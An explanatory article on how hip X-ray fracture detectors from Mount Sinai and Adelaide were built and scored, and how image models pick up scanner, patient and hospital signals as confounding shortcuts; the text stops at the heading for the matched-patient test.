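# Hip fracture detection models that rely on scanner, patient and hospital data hidden in the X-ray

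## How hip X-rays are taken and how fracture detectors are scored

A hip fracture detector is a program that gives each hip X-ray a score, with a higher score meaning a fracture is more likely. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained one on X-rays from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, and it distinguished fractures from non-fractures moderately well. It did no better than chance when they compared fracture patients only with people without fractures who were similar in age, symptoms, scanner and hospital handling. The same researchers ran a similar test, with fewer variables, on a second detector from Adelaide in Australia, and its performance remained near-perfect.

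Both results come from retrospective research on stored X-rays, and neither is evidence that a patient was harmed. The way a hip X-ray is taken helps explain how one program could lose all its ability to detect fractures and the other none, because the image captures a good deal besides bone.

### The injury, and the films that miss it

A hip fracture is a break in the upper end of the thigh bone, also called a proximal femoral fracture. More than 72,000 people a year need hospital care for one in England, Wales, Northern Ireland and Jersey, and they fill about one in every 30 hospital beds, according to the Royal College of Physicians (2026). The National Hip Fracture Database (2025), which audits this care, reports that most patients are over 80 and that 94% survive the first month. *Epidemiology of Hip Fractures Due to Falls* reports that 17% to 25% of older patients die within a year,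 and that only 40% to 60% of survivors can walk as well as before by then.

Nearly all patients with a hip fracture need an operation, and NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends doing it on the day of admission or the day after. Missing a fracture delays treatment and carries other risks. *The Necessity of CT Hip Scans in the Investigation of Occult Hip Fractures* lists among them that the broken ends shift and that the bone fails to heal. Surgeons can often fix an undisplaced break of the femoral neck with screws, but they usually have to replace part or all of the joint once the ends have shifted.

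Some fractures, called occult fractures, do not show on the first X-rays. Everything along the beam overlaps in the image, so a fine crack whose edges are still aligned may not be visible. Changing the angle of the beam can reveal it. Harding, Chesser and Bradley (2013), in *The Bristol Hip View*, followed 166 patients with a suspected hip fracture at one English hospital. Of the 61 who had a fracture, six had an occult one, and an extra X-ray with the beam tilted by 30 degrees showed five of those six.

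Estimates of how common occult hip fractures are depend on which patients are counted. *Investigation of Occult Hip Fractures* (Gill, Smith and colleagues, 2013) reports that the first X-rays miss up to 10% of hip fractures. *An Umbrella Review and Updated Meta-Analysis of Imaging Modalities* (Jorisal, Sulay and Octavius, 2024) gives a figure of 44.8%, but only for patients whose doctors still suspected a fracture after a clear X-ray and investigated further. In those patients, it puts the sensitivity of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the share of fractures it finds, at 98%, compared with 94% for computed tomography (CT), though most of the pooled studies had some risk of bias. MRI can detect fluid and blood in the marrow around a crack, whereas CT relies on a visible break in the bone. NICE recommends MRI if a fracture is still suspected after a clear X-ray, or CT if MRI is unsuitable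 or unavailable within 24 hours.

Doctors also miss fractures that a further look would have found. *A Pain in the Groin* (2017), a safety alert from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, cites national incident data in which one reason was that staff accepted a normal X-ray even though the patient's pain continued. A program that reads X-rays could help a tired doctor notice a faint crack, but it cannot find a crack that doesn't show on the image.

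### From the fall to the report

Suppose an 84-year-old woman falls in her kitchen and cannot get up. An ambulance takes her to the emergency department. Her groin hurts, and her leg is shortened and turned outward. In *Impact of hip fracture on survival, disability, pain, and health-related quality of life in Zimbabwe*, a surgeon could diagnose a hip fracture from a fall and symptoms like these when no X-ray was available. Here, a doctor orders an X-ray and marks it urgent, which influences which room, machine and staff will be used to take it.

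At the hospital where Harding and colleagues worked, radiographers X-rayed such patients on the emergency trolley instead of the X-ray table. For people who come to a clinic after months of hip pain, *Assessment of the young adult hip joint using plain radiographs* describes a frontal film of the pelvis taken lying down and another taken standing, which can make arthritic changes easier to see. Few people with a freshly broken hip could stand for it. *Comparison between Hip Internal Rotation Assistive Device and Conventional Radiograph Positioning* explains that the leg should point inward by 15 to 20 degrees for the frontal film, because outward rotation distorts the image and may hide problems in the femoral neck. Our patient's leg points outward and hurts when anyone moves it, so its position on the film gives some indication of how likely a fracture is, even before anyone looks for a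 crack. The side view is even harder to take. In the Bristol study, it gave incomplete information in 20 of 40 patients with a broken femoral neck, partly because radiographers could not get frail people into position.

The equipment also affects the image. In computed radiography, the X-rays strike a cassette, which a separate reader scans; in digital radiography, the picture appears on the screen straight after the exposure. X-ray detectors differ in grain, and each manufacturer's software sets contrast and sharpness differently. A radiologist may disregard a slightly softer image, but such differences change thousands of pixels in a program's input. The Mount Sinai X-rays came from 12 devices by four manufacturers, and Badgeley and colleagues found that the device was the largest source of variation between the images.

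Every film should also carry an L or an R for the side of the body. The radiographer either places a small marker that blocks X-rays beside the patient before the exposure or adds a digital letter afterwards. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use in a pediatric medical imaging department* (Chung, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) checked 421 films of all body parts at a children's hospital in Adelaide (not the hospital that supplied the Adelaide model's training films). Staff had met the preferred standard, a physical marker on the correct side, in 23.5% of the films from the X-ray department and in none of the 56 from portable machines. The percentages will differ for adult hips, but the audit shows how a side marker can reveal where a film was taken. Radiographers sometimes write other things on films, and Harding and colleagues removed all such additions before asking doctors to read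 the images blind.

The area shown in a hip X-ray varies because some radiographers narrow the beam more tightly than others. Software often reshapes the image further before a model receives it. Badgeley and colleagues shrank their films and padded them to 299 by 299 pixels, so the width of the padding depended on each film's original shape. They point out that misleading signals may appear at the edge of the image, outside the patient. Cropping close to the joint removes those signals but leaves any texture the scanner gave to the bone.

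Finally, a radiologist reads the film, usually knowing why it was ordered and perhaps with other images to consult, and dictates a report. For the Mount Sinai model, a text-reading program extracted the label, "fracture" or "no fracture", from that report. Because the radiologist had more information than a single film, Badgeley and colleagues warn that a fracture may not be visible on every film labeled "fracture". When it isn't visible, a model can get the answer right only by luck or by using something other than the fracture.

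These traces can do harm because a patient's condition affects which machine takes the X-ray. Emergency patients are X-rayed on the emergency room's equipment, a man with a stiff hip goes to the outpatient department, and a patient too ill to leave the ward is X-rayed with a portable machine. About three in every 100 hip fractures happen to people already in hospital, according to the National Hip Fracture Database. Badgeley and colleagues saw signs of this sorting in their own data. When they balanced the patients for symptoms as well as age and sex, the odds of a fracture on the two most-used devices also evened out, even though they had not yet balanced for device.

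### What the file holds and what the model receives

Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). A DICOM file contains the pixels and a header, which is a table of fields describing how the image was made. Badgeley and colleagues took the technical details of each exposure from the header. They left hundreds of other fields unused, most of them minor details such as the height of the table. Other facts, including the patients' symptoms and how long the radiologist took to read the film, came from the clinical notes. Researchers in this field loosely use "metadata" for both the header data and the facts from the notes.

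The two fracture detectors that went through the matched test receive only the pixels and none of this metadata. Such a model relies on metadata in the sense that it responds to image features that correlate with the scanner, the patient's age or the urgency of the order, and so in effect infers them. Deleting the header would therefore not change its output. Badgeley and colleagues also built models that take the metadata as input, which they call multimodal. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both appear in the same paper, but the behaviour of a multimodal model is little evidence of what an image-only model picks up unaided.

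### From pixels to a score

Both detectors are convolutional neural networks. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, which produces a map of where a pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Later layers process these maps in the same way to detect larger and more complicated patterns, and a last step combines the results into one score. Training adjusts some or all of the network's numbers so that the scores better match the labels on thousands of example films. It favors any pattern that improves the match, whether that pattern is a crack in the bone or a letter in the corner of the film.

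The model classifies a film as showing a fracture if its score is above a chosen value, called the operating point. In an invented example of nine films, the four with fractures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five without score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Sensitivity is the share of films with fractures that the model classifies as showing one, and specificity is the share of films without fractures that it classifies as showing none.

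| Operating point | Fractures reported | Sensitivity | Non-fractures left alone | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold catches the last fracture but adds another false alarm. To compare models without first choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen fracture film scores higher than a randomly chosen non-fracture film. The nine films form 20 such pairs, and the fracture film scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

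The AUC is convenient because it does not depend on how rare fractures are, but for the same reason it does not show what share of a model's alarms would be false on the ward. In the Mount Sinai collection, about 3% of films had a fracture label. At that rate, 1,000 films contain 30 fractures. A model with 75% sensitivity and 80% specificity would find 22 or 23 of them and raise 194 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in ten would be real.

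### Confounders and shortcuts

*Effects of Capacity-Related Delay to Hip Fracture Surgery on Mortality* provides an example of confounding outside computer vision. Among patients whose surgery was delayed for medical reasons, 13% died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of those delayed because the hospital lacked capacity. The first group was sicker to begin with. A simple comparison of delayed and prompt patients would therefore attribute to the delay deaths that illness helped to cause. Illness is a confounder here because it is associated with both delay and death and distorts the apparent link between them.

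The scanner can distort the link between how an X-ray looks and whether a fracture is present. Each scanner gives its films a certain look, and if one of them serves the emergency department, there will also be more fractures among its films. The scanner is then a confounder in the data, whether or not anyone trains a model on them. Once a model uses the scanner's look to predict the label, that look becomes a shortcut, which is a signal that predicts the label in the development data but is not the disease itself.

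In the nine-film example, three of the four fracture films and one of the five other films might have come from the emergency department's machine. A program that reports a fracture whenever it recognises that machine would then have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80%, the same figures as in the first row of the table, without examining any bone. If the non-fracture films had come from the same machines in the same proportions as the fracture films, the program would have reported a fracture in three-quarters of both groups, making it useless for telling them apart.

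Features such as which scanner took the X-ray can be easier for a model to detect than a fracture. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Identification and Evaluation of Bone Fractures* (Tieu, Kroen and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of models by Kitamura that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.95, and film position and metal hardware with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Testing a model on new X-rays from the same hospital would not reveal that it relies on such features, because the same kinds of patients go to the same machines there. A model's score can also depend partly on the fracture and partly on the scanner, and an ordinary AUC does not separate the two.

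## The Adelaide detector of 2017

Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, reported an AUC of 0.994 for a detector they had trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, a large public teaching hospital in South Australia. As far as they knew, nobody had reported a higher figure for automated diagnosis in any large medical study. They posted the preprint in November 2017, soon after other teams had claimed to match specialists at reading retinal photographs and diagnosing skin cancer. The same model's performance stayed near-perfect in the later matched test.

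### The films and their labels

The films were all the pelvic X-rays that the hospital took between 2005 and 2015, on whatever equipment it had at the time. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), which tested the same model again, gives the fullest count. The team started with 64,858 studies, of which 30,186 had no frontal film of the pelvis. They split the other 34,672 films into left and right hips, which gave 69,344 images. They then dropped the 18,981 images that showed metal from an earlier operation, because a fracture looks different in a hip with an implant, leaving 50,363. More than a quarter of the hips were therefore outside the model's scope. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022), a doctoral thesis, adds that if a patient had metal in only one hip, the other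 hip stayed in the data.

Each image needed a label, and hip fractures are easier to label than most diseases because a broken hip soon causes severe pain and leaves the patient unable to walk. A fracture that doctors missed on the first X-ray should therefore appear later in the surgical records, a radiology report or the death records. Gale and colleagues expected labels from these records to be more than 99% accurate, even allowing for a few patients who had moved to other hospitals.

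The team first labeled the images automatically, marking an image as a fracture if the orthopaedic surgeons' records or certain keywords in the radiology report indicated one, and as a non-fracture otherwise. Oakden-Rayner, the team's radiologist, then labeled the whole test set by hand using every available source and found that about 95% of the automatic labels were correct. This accuracy is unimpressive because calling every image a non-fracture would have been right 90% of the time, since only about one test image in ten showed a fracture.

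Most of the label errors were fractures that the automatic search had missed. To find them, the team trained a network on the flawed labels and listed the images labeled "no fracture" that it scored as fractures. When a network is trained on mostly correct labels, its scores will contradict some of the incorrect ones, so some of these apparent false alarms were real fractures. Oakden-Rayner reviewed the list and corrected the labels. The team repeated this process several times and finished with one review of the labeled fractures that the model had missed. By then she had reviewed 3,371 cases, or 7.4% of the dataset, and label accuracy on the test set had risen from about 95% to over 99.9%.

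The method catches an error only where the model's prediction differs from the label. If the records omitted a fracture and the model missed it too, nobody looked at the image again, and it stayed in the training data as a healthy hip. Faint cracks are the most likely to be missed this way. Oakden-Rayner had reviewed the whole test set, so it did not have this weakness.

### From the archive to a score

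An examination for a suspected hip fracture at the Adelaide hospital might include a frontal film of the pelvis, a side view of the hip and a chest X-ray. Gale and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 581 cases to pick out the frontal pelvic film, and it was more than 99% accurate on 300 others.

The next network finds the neck of the thigh bone on each side and crops a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels around it. The square covers less than an eighth of the film, which measures more than 3,000 pixels in each direction, but it keeps the original resolution. Shrinking the whole film, as was done for the Mount Sinai model, can blur a fine crack. On manual review, 97% of the Adelaide crops were adequate, meaning they included the ball of the joint and the two bony prominences below the neck. The rest were missing part of the region where a fracture could lie.

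Another small network removes hips with implanted metal. Its 5,330 training cases came from a keyword search of the radiology reports, and it detected every implant in 300 validation cases. The radiologist spent no more than an hour labeling cases for each of the three networks. Gale and colleagues presented the sequence as fully automatic, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention that people reviewed every film the networks let through. The published scores may therefore be slightly better than an unattended system would achieve.

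Each remaining crop goes to the classifier, a DenseNet with 172 layers. A DenseNet has direct connections from earlier layers to later ones, so fine detail picked up by an early layer can reach the end of the network without passing through every layer in between. The Adelaide version was deep but narrow, with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. Its AUC on the validation images was 0.035 higher than that of a ten-layer network with 4.7 million adjustable numbers, and higher by the same margin than that of networks other researchers had trained on everyday photographs. The networks trained on photographs needed shrunken X-rays, which may explain the gap, but they also differed from the DenseNet in other ways.

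Gale and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks. The main one was to tell fractures from non-fractures. The other was to classify each X-ray as showing a fracture inside the joint capsule (the sleeve of tissue around the joint), a fracture outside it, or no fracture. They added this second task because similar additions had improved earlier medical models.

They also shifted, rotated and slanted the training images slightly at random, so that the network could not depend on an exact position. To reduce the differences in pixel values that remained after processing, they used histogram matching, which adjusts the spread of light and dark pixels in one image to resemble that of another. This probably weakened some of the differences in brightness and contrast between machines, though it would not remove the grain of a particular detector. Each of these alterations raised the AUC on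 the validation images by about 0.01. The final model went through the training set 25 times, which took about 22 hours on a workstation with two graphics cards.

### The test and the comparison with radiologists

Gale and colleagues divided their 53,278 hip images into 45,492 for training, 4,432 for choosing the model's settings and 3,354 for the final test, with no patient in more than one group. All the test images came from the emergency department. They considered this the hardest setting because doctors there often have no side view or CT scan at first and must start treatment before a radiologist has written a report.

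Of the 3,354 test images, 348 showed a fracture. The AUC of 0.994 was close to a perfect ranking. The team also reported precision (the share of the model's alarms that are real fractures) and recall (another name for sensitivity) at two operating points, one favoring fewer false alarms and the other fewer missed fractures. The last two columns below are estimates from the rounded percentages.

| | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) | Fractures missed, of 348 | False alarms |
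|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, high precision | 97% (95–99) | 92% (89–95) | about 28 | about 10 |
| Model, high sensitivity | 92% (89–94) | 95% (92–97) | about 17 | about 29 |
| Radiologists, estimated from reports | 93% (90–95) | 97% (95–99) | about 10 | about 25 |

To compare their detector with an earlier one by Kazi and colleagues, the team used all 348 fractures but only 348 of the other images. Recall was still 95%, but precision rose to 99% because there were far fewer healthy hips to mistake for fractures. The best version of the earlier detector had a precision of 91% and a recall of 85%, and it needed a person to mark the femoral neck first. However, Kazi and colleagues had tested it on 270 images of their own, so the two detectors were not tested on the same images.

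For the 2017 paper, Gale and colleagues assessed radiologists using the reports they had written about the test patients in their ordinary work at the hospital, and had no radiologist read the test images specifically for the study. They counted a report as an error only if the diagnosis later proved wrong, if the radiologist had clearly needed another image to make it, or if the report left no doubt that further imaging was necessary. They counted a fracture as found when the radiologist described a subtle fracture and suggested CT to confirm it, but counted a failure when the radiologist called the appearance equivocal and recommended CT.

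The radiologists often had more information than the model. They could have seen a side view or spoken to the doctor who examined the patient, and some could have looked at a follow-up scan first, since many reports became final only hours after the X-ray. The team assumed that none of this had helped, so they called their estimate an upper bound on what people could do with the frontal film alone. The model performed close to that estimate at both operating points, and the team found no significant difference. The title's claim of "radiologist-level" performance is based on this comparison and was a reasonable reading of a strong result.

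Failing to find a difference between the model and the radiologists among 348 fractures does not establish equivalence, the word used in the abstract. At the high-precision setting, the model missed nearly three times as many fractures as the radiologists, and the intervals for recall only just touch. The scoring rules did not always favor the radiologists. If a radiologist suspected a subtle fracture and advised a CT that turned out to be clear, the rules counted a false alarm, although the advice was sensible. Gale and colleagues acknowledged that human performance was hard to estimate from reports and were already preparing a direct comparison, which appeared in 2022.

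Some of the counts are also inconsistent, both within and between publications. The 2017 results list 348 fractures and 2,997 other images, which add up to 3,345 images rather than 3,354, perhaps because someone swapped two digits. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) repeated the AUC of 0.994 and the 348 fractures but described a test set of 4,577 images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also had 4,577 images, but their text lists 640 fractures and their table of dataset characteristics lists 356. These discrepancies make it unsafe to combine the 2017 results with fracture counts from the later papers, though they don't undermine the AUC.

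### What the 2017 test left open

Every film came from one hospital, so the result could not show how the model would perform with other machines, patients and X-ray practices. Oakden-Rayner describes an earlier case in which American breast screening programs adopted an older kind of detection software in the 1990s and 2000s after promising early studies, but found no benefit to patients and possibly some harm. The Adelaide team did not publish a test on another hospital's films until 2022, when they used X-rays from Stanford in California.

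The AUC also covered obvious and faint fractures together. The 2017 paper did not report results separately by fracture type or by patient age and sex. A model can miss many fractures of an uncommon type and still have a high overall AUC. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) later reported that the Adelaide model was less sensitive to subtle fractures than to fractures overall.

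The team also did not examine whether the score depended on anything besides the fracture. The department that ordered the film was one possible shortcut. About 19% of the emergency patients in the test set had a fracture, compared with about 12% of the patients in the training and validation sets, which also included outpatients and inpatients. Any sign that a film came from the emergency department would therefore have helped the model predict the label during training. It could not have raised the test score, because all the test films came from the emergency department.

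The test had another partial safeguard. Most films supplied an image of each hip, so a fracture patient's healthy hip usually appeared among the non-fracture images. Both hips shared the same scanner, patient age and urgency, so a model that relied only on those factors could not have told them apart. But these healthy hips made up at most about one in nine of the non-fracture images. The rest came from other emergency patients, who may have been younger, in less pain or X-rayed on a different machine, and a model could have benefited from any of these differences.

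A 2018 paper by Gale and colleagues gave some indirect evidence that the network had learned what a fracture looks like. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to describe each fracture in a sentence, using only the classifier's last internal map of the image. The classifier had never been given labels for how far the broken ends had shifted or whether the bone had shattered, yet the sentences described such features appropriately in 98% of 200 test fractures, according to the radiologist who had written the labels for those features. The map must therefore have contained a good deal of information about the fracture itself. The result does not show how much the fracture score depended on that information, or whether the map also contained traces of the scanner.

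Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the Adelaide dataset did not include the models of the X-ray machines or their exposure settings, so it was not possible to check directly whether the detector relied on the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues had this information for their own films at Mount Sinai.

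## What the Mount Sinai study could read from a hip X-ray

Several of the Mount Sinai researchers had already found that a neural network trained on chest X-rays could recognise which hospital had taken them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained pneumonia detection models on the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and kept those from Indiana for testing.

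About 34% of the Mount Sinai films were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% at each of the other two sources. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, and so from very ill patients. The program that labeled them also counted pneumonia when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

A pneumonia model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films together had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from both, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. AUC measures how often a model ranks a film with pneumonia above one without it. The combined AUC was higher because in many of these pairs the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH, so the model could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the films by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. On films from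 Indiana the model's AUC was 0.815, about the same as on the Mount Sinai films alone, so most of the drop from 0.931 probably occurred because the model could no longer use the hospital as a clue.

The team then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia, and changed the share of cases that came from each hospital. When the cases were split evenly, the AUC was 0.739 at the hospitals that supplied the training films and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

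Another network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 films. Zech and colleagues noticed only after looking through the images that the two places used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed.

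*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by one of the team, includes heatmaps of the image regions that raised or lowered a model's score. One X-ray had a higher pneumonia score than 97% of the collection, even though the parts of the lung that looked most suspicious had lowered its score. The largest contributions came from the bottom edge of the image. The team could not work out which differences between hospitals mattered, because heatmaps are only a rough guide to what a network responds to and the public NIH collection did not record which X-rays came from portable machines. They had much fuller records for hip X-rays from their own health system.

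### The Mount Sinai collection

Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients, taken in routine care between 2008 and 2016, and used all but 45 of them. The X-rays included 7,929 from the emergency department, 4,183 from the wards and 3,444 from outpatient clinics, and about a third had no department on record. The team set aside a quarter of the X-rays for testing, and no patient had X-rays in both the test set and the rest.

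Only 779 films (3%) were labeled as having a fracture, with 572 in the training set and 207 in the test set. The program that read the radiologists' reports was trained on examples that people had labeled "acute fracture" or "no acute fracture" by hand. It counted a fracture anywhere in the image, so a broken pelvis could make a film positive, and it treated a report that didn't mention a fracture as negative. The team checked the program on 100 further reports. If they drew those at random, only about three would have described a fracture, too few to measure how often the program missed one.

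Besides the fracture label, the team gathered five patient variables and 14 hospital process variables for each film, as far as the records allowed.

| Kind | Variables |
|---|---|
| Patient | Age, sex, body mass index, reported pain, recent fall |
| Process: equipment and exposure | Scanner model, scanner manufacturer, radiation dose, side of the body shown |
| Process: place and staff | Department, technician, radiologist |
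| Process: timing and urgency | Order priority, date, day of the week, wait from order to X-ray, wait from X-ray to first reading, wait from X-ray to final reading |

The article's main text names these 13 process variables, and the fourteenth may be the time of day, which the team mentions when explaining its choices. Some were known risk factors for fracture or common reasons for ordering a hip X-ray, and others had come up in earlier work on image recognition. The team got the idea of including times and dates from a study of laboratory tests by Agniel and colleagues. For 68% of the tests associated with patients' deaths, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did.

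Pain and falls are patient variables, but the team identified them by searching for certain words in the recorded reason for the X-ray. Patients with fractures were more likely than others to have a fall recorded and less likely to have pain recorded. A broken hip probably doesn't hurt less than the usual complaints, but a doctor who writes "fall" on the order may leave out "pain". If so, the pain variable partly reflects how doctors fill in forms.

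### From 89,401 pixels to ten numbers

The Mount Sinai model is much simpler than the Adelaide one, and most of it was never trained on X-rays. It processes each X-ray in four steps.

First, software shrinks and pads each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and adjusts it so that all the X-rays have the same average brightness and overall contrast. A scanner that produced uniformly darker images would no longer stand out for that reason alone.

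The team then ran the X-ray through Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs from ImageNet. They removed the network's last layer, which classifies the object, and kept the 2,048 maps computed just before it. Each map is a grid of only eight by eight values, and averaging each map reduces the X-ray to a list of 2,048 numbers. The average does not preserve where a pattern was, and a pattern that appears in only one position is diluted by the other 63.

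Principal component analysis reduces the list of 2,048 numbers to ten. The first is the weighted combination of the 2,048 that varies most across the films, and each later one is the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation. Together, these ten principal components captured 68% of the variation. The analysis ignores the labels and selects components only by how much the films vary along them, whether the cause is the scanner, the patient's build or the bone. A fine crack changes little of the image, so it could easily end up in the 32% that the analysis discards.

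The last step is logistic regression, which turns the ten numbers into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

x₁ to x₁₀ are the film's ten components, and training sets the eleven values of b. A positive weight means a larger value of that component makes the target more likely. The team fitted a separate regression for each of the 20 targets (fracture, the five patient variables and the 14 process variables), using the same ten components. For eight numeric targets, such as the year, they also fitted a linear regression to predict the value itself.

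Eleven adjustable values is very few compared with the 1.4 million in the Adelaide classifier. Badgeley and colleagues chose this design to train and compare many models quickly, and they did not tune the settings for the best fracture detector. Their fracture result is therefore a poor guide to how well a purpose-built model could have done on the same films.

### Twenty predictions

All 20 targets could be predicted better than chance. The highest scores among the patient and process variables were for the scanner, its manufacturer and the priority of the order.

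| Target | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 1.00 | 1.00–1.00 |
| Scanner manufacturer | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Order priority | 0.79 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Fracture | 0.78 | 0.74–0.81 |

The team found that the number of examples for each target did not explain why some targets scored higher than others.

It is not very surprising that an X-ray shows something of a patient's age or sex. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* recounts that networks can also predict both, along with smoking and blood pressure, from photographs of the retina. It is more surprising that a model can predict how long a film will wait for a radiologist to read it, since the wait comes after the X-ray is taken. But hospitals tend to read urgent films sooner, and an urgent film may come from a particular machine or show a patient who could not lie straight.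 A model can use such signs to predict the wait.

Among the targets predicted as numbers, the year of the order was predicted best, with an R² of 0.39, meaning that the predictions explained 39% of the variation in the year. The year may have been partly predictable because hospitals replace machines and change software over time.

The team also grouped the films by the similarity of their image features, without giving the software a target to predict. The films clustered mainly by scanner, and within each scanner by the side of the body shown. The scanner accounted for 59% of the variation in the first principal component and was the best single predictor of eight of the first ten components. A model that receives only these components therefore receives a lot of information about the scanner.

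The AUC of 1.00 for the scanner means that the model could always tell the two most common scanners apart, not that it could identify which of the 12 devices took a film. To use logistic regression, the team had to reduce every target to two values. They split continuous variables such as age at the median and sorted days into weekdays and weekends. For most variables with several categories, including the scanner, they kept the two most common values and ignored films with any other. The evidence that other scanners also left traces in the films comes from the clustering.

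In the Mount Sinai study, a model could identify the scanner from the X-ray with perfect accuracy, but neither the scanner alone nor all the process variables together predicted fractures perfectly. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy" as a known example. If this refers to the Mount Sinai study, it has the direction of the prediction backwards.

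### Predicting fractures without the image

Recognising the scanner helps a model detect fractures only if the scanner is related to fractures. At Mount Sinai, 15 of the 19 patient and process variables were associated with fracture by Fisher's exact test, which compares the counts in a two-by-two table (for example, fracture or not by emergency department or not) with those expected by chance. The other four were associated with fracture on at least one scanner when the team examined each scanner separately.

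The result for those four is weaker than it appears, because testing several variables on several machines makes chance associations more likely. The test also treats every film as independent, although patients had between two and three films each on average. Neither problem casts much doubt on the overall pattern, because the process variables predicted fractures very well.

Badgeley and colleagues fitted one model to the process variables alone, without the image or the patient's age or symptoms. Its AUC was 0.89 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.91), compared with 0.78 for a model given only the image and 0.79 for one given only the five patient variables. Adding the image to the process variables did not improve performance.

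The team allowed only inputs that were available when the X-ray was taken. A visible fracture could affect how soon someone reads the film, so this restriction kept the process variables from predicting fractures by recording how the hospital responded to the image. These variables could still reflect what staff suspected beforehand, for example through an order marked urgent.

In the study's 2018 preprint, Badgeley and colleagues compared the models at the operating points that best balanced sensitivity and specificity on the 5,970 test films. The image model found 153 of the 207 fractures and raised 1,480 false alarms, so about one alarm in 11 was real. A model using the patient and process variables without the image found 185 fractures, with slightly fewer false alarms (1,424).

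The comparison shows how much inferring the process variables could help a fracture detector at Mount Sinai, especially one trained on only 572 fracture films. But the image model in the comparison was weak, and the records cannot replace an X-ray. They indicate which patients are likely to have a fracture, while a surgeon needs to know whether a particular patient has one and where the bone has broken.

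### Encoding a signal and using it

The scanner and fracture regressions used the same ten components as inputs, so the fracture model had access to information about the scanner. Researchers often say that such features encode the scanner. Whether the fracture model used this information depends on its weights, which cannot be inferred from the high AUC for predicting the scanner.

Suppose that two numbers describe each film instead of ten. The first is 1 for scanner A and 0 for scanner B, and the second measures a break in the outline of the bone. A model can always identify the scanner from the first number alone. One fracture model might add the two numbers, while another might use only the second. If a film from each scanner scores 0.4 for the outline, the first fracture model gives 1.4 to the film from scanner A and 0.4 to the film from scanner B, while the second gives both 0.4. Both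 fracture models received the same two numbers for each film, but only the first used the scanner.

Comparing the fracture scores with the scanners also would not show whether the model used scanner information. If a higher proportion of scanner A's films showed fractures, even a model that responded only to broken bone would give those films higher scores on average, so its scores would be correlated with the scanner.

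*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a later study, compares how strongly large general-purpose networks encode 24 patient characteristics with how much the networks use them to predict disease. The networks' features encoded sex most strongly, with an AUC of 0.942, but sex contributed almost nothing to the prediction of disease. Heart failure had a lower AUC, 0.774, but contributed more to it. A ranking of variables by how well a model can predict them, such as the one from Mount Sinai, therefore doesn't show how much a disease model relies on each one.

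A network trained for one task may also retain only part of the information an image contains about another. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports on three networks trained to detect abnormalities on chest X-rays. The researchers froze the networks and tried to predict patients' ages from their internal features. The predictions were off by 11 to 12 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age from the start. The X-rays therefore contained far more information about age than the researchers could recover from the disease networks. At Mount Sinai, training on fractures could not have filtered out scanner information in this way, because the team kept the features learned from photographs unchanged and only the final weights could favor the fracture over the scanner.

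To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change how the signal relates to the disease and see whether performance changes. Zech and colleagues did this by changing the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital. For hip fractures, Badgeley and colleagues kept the same trained model and changed the test set, choosing non-fracture X-rays that resembled the fracture X-rays in the patient and process variables.

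## Testing the model on matched patients

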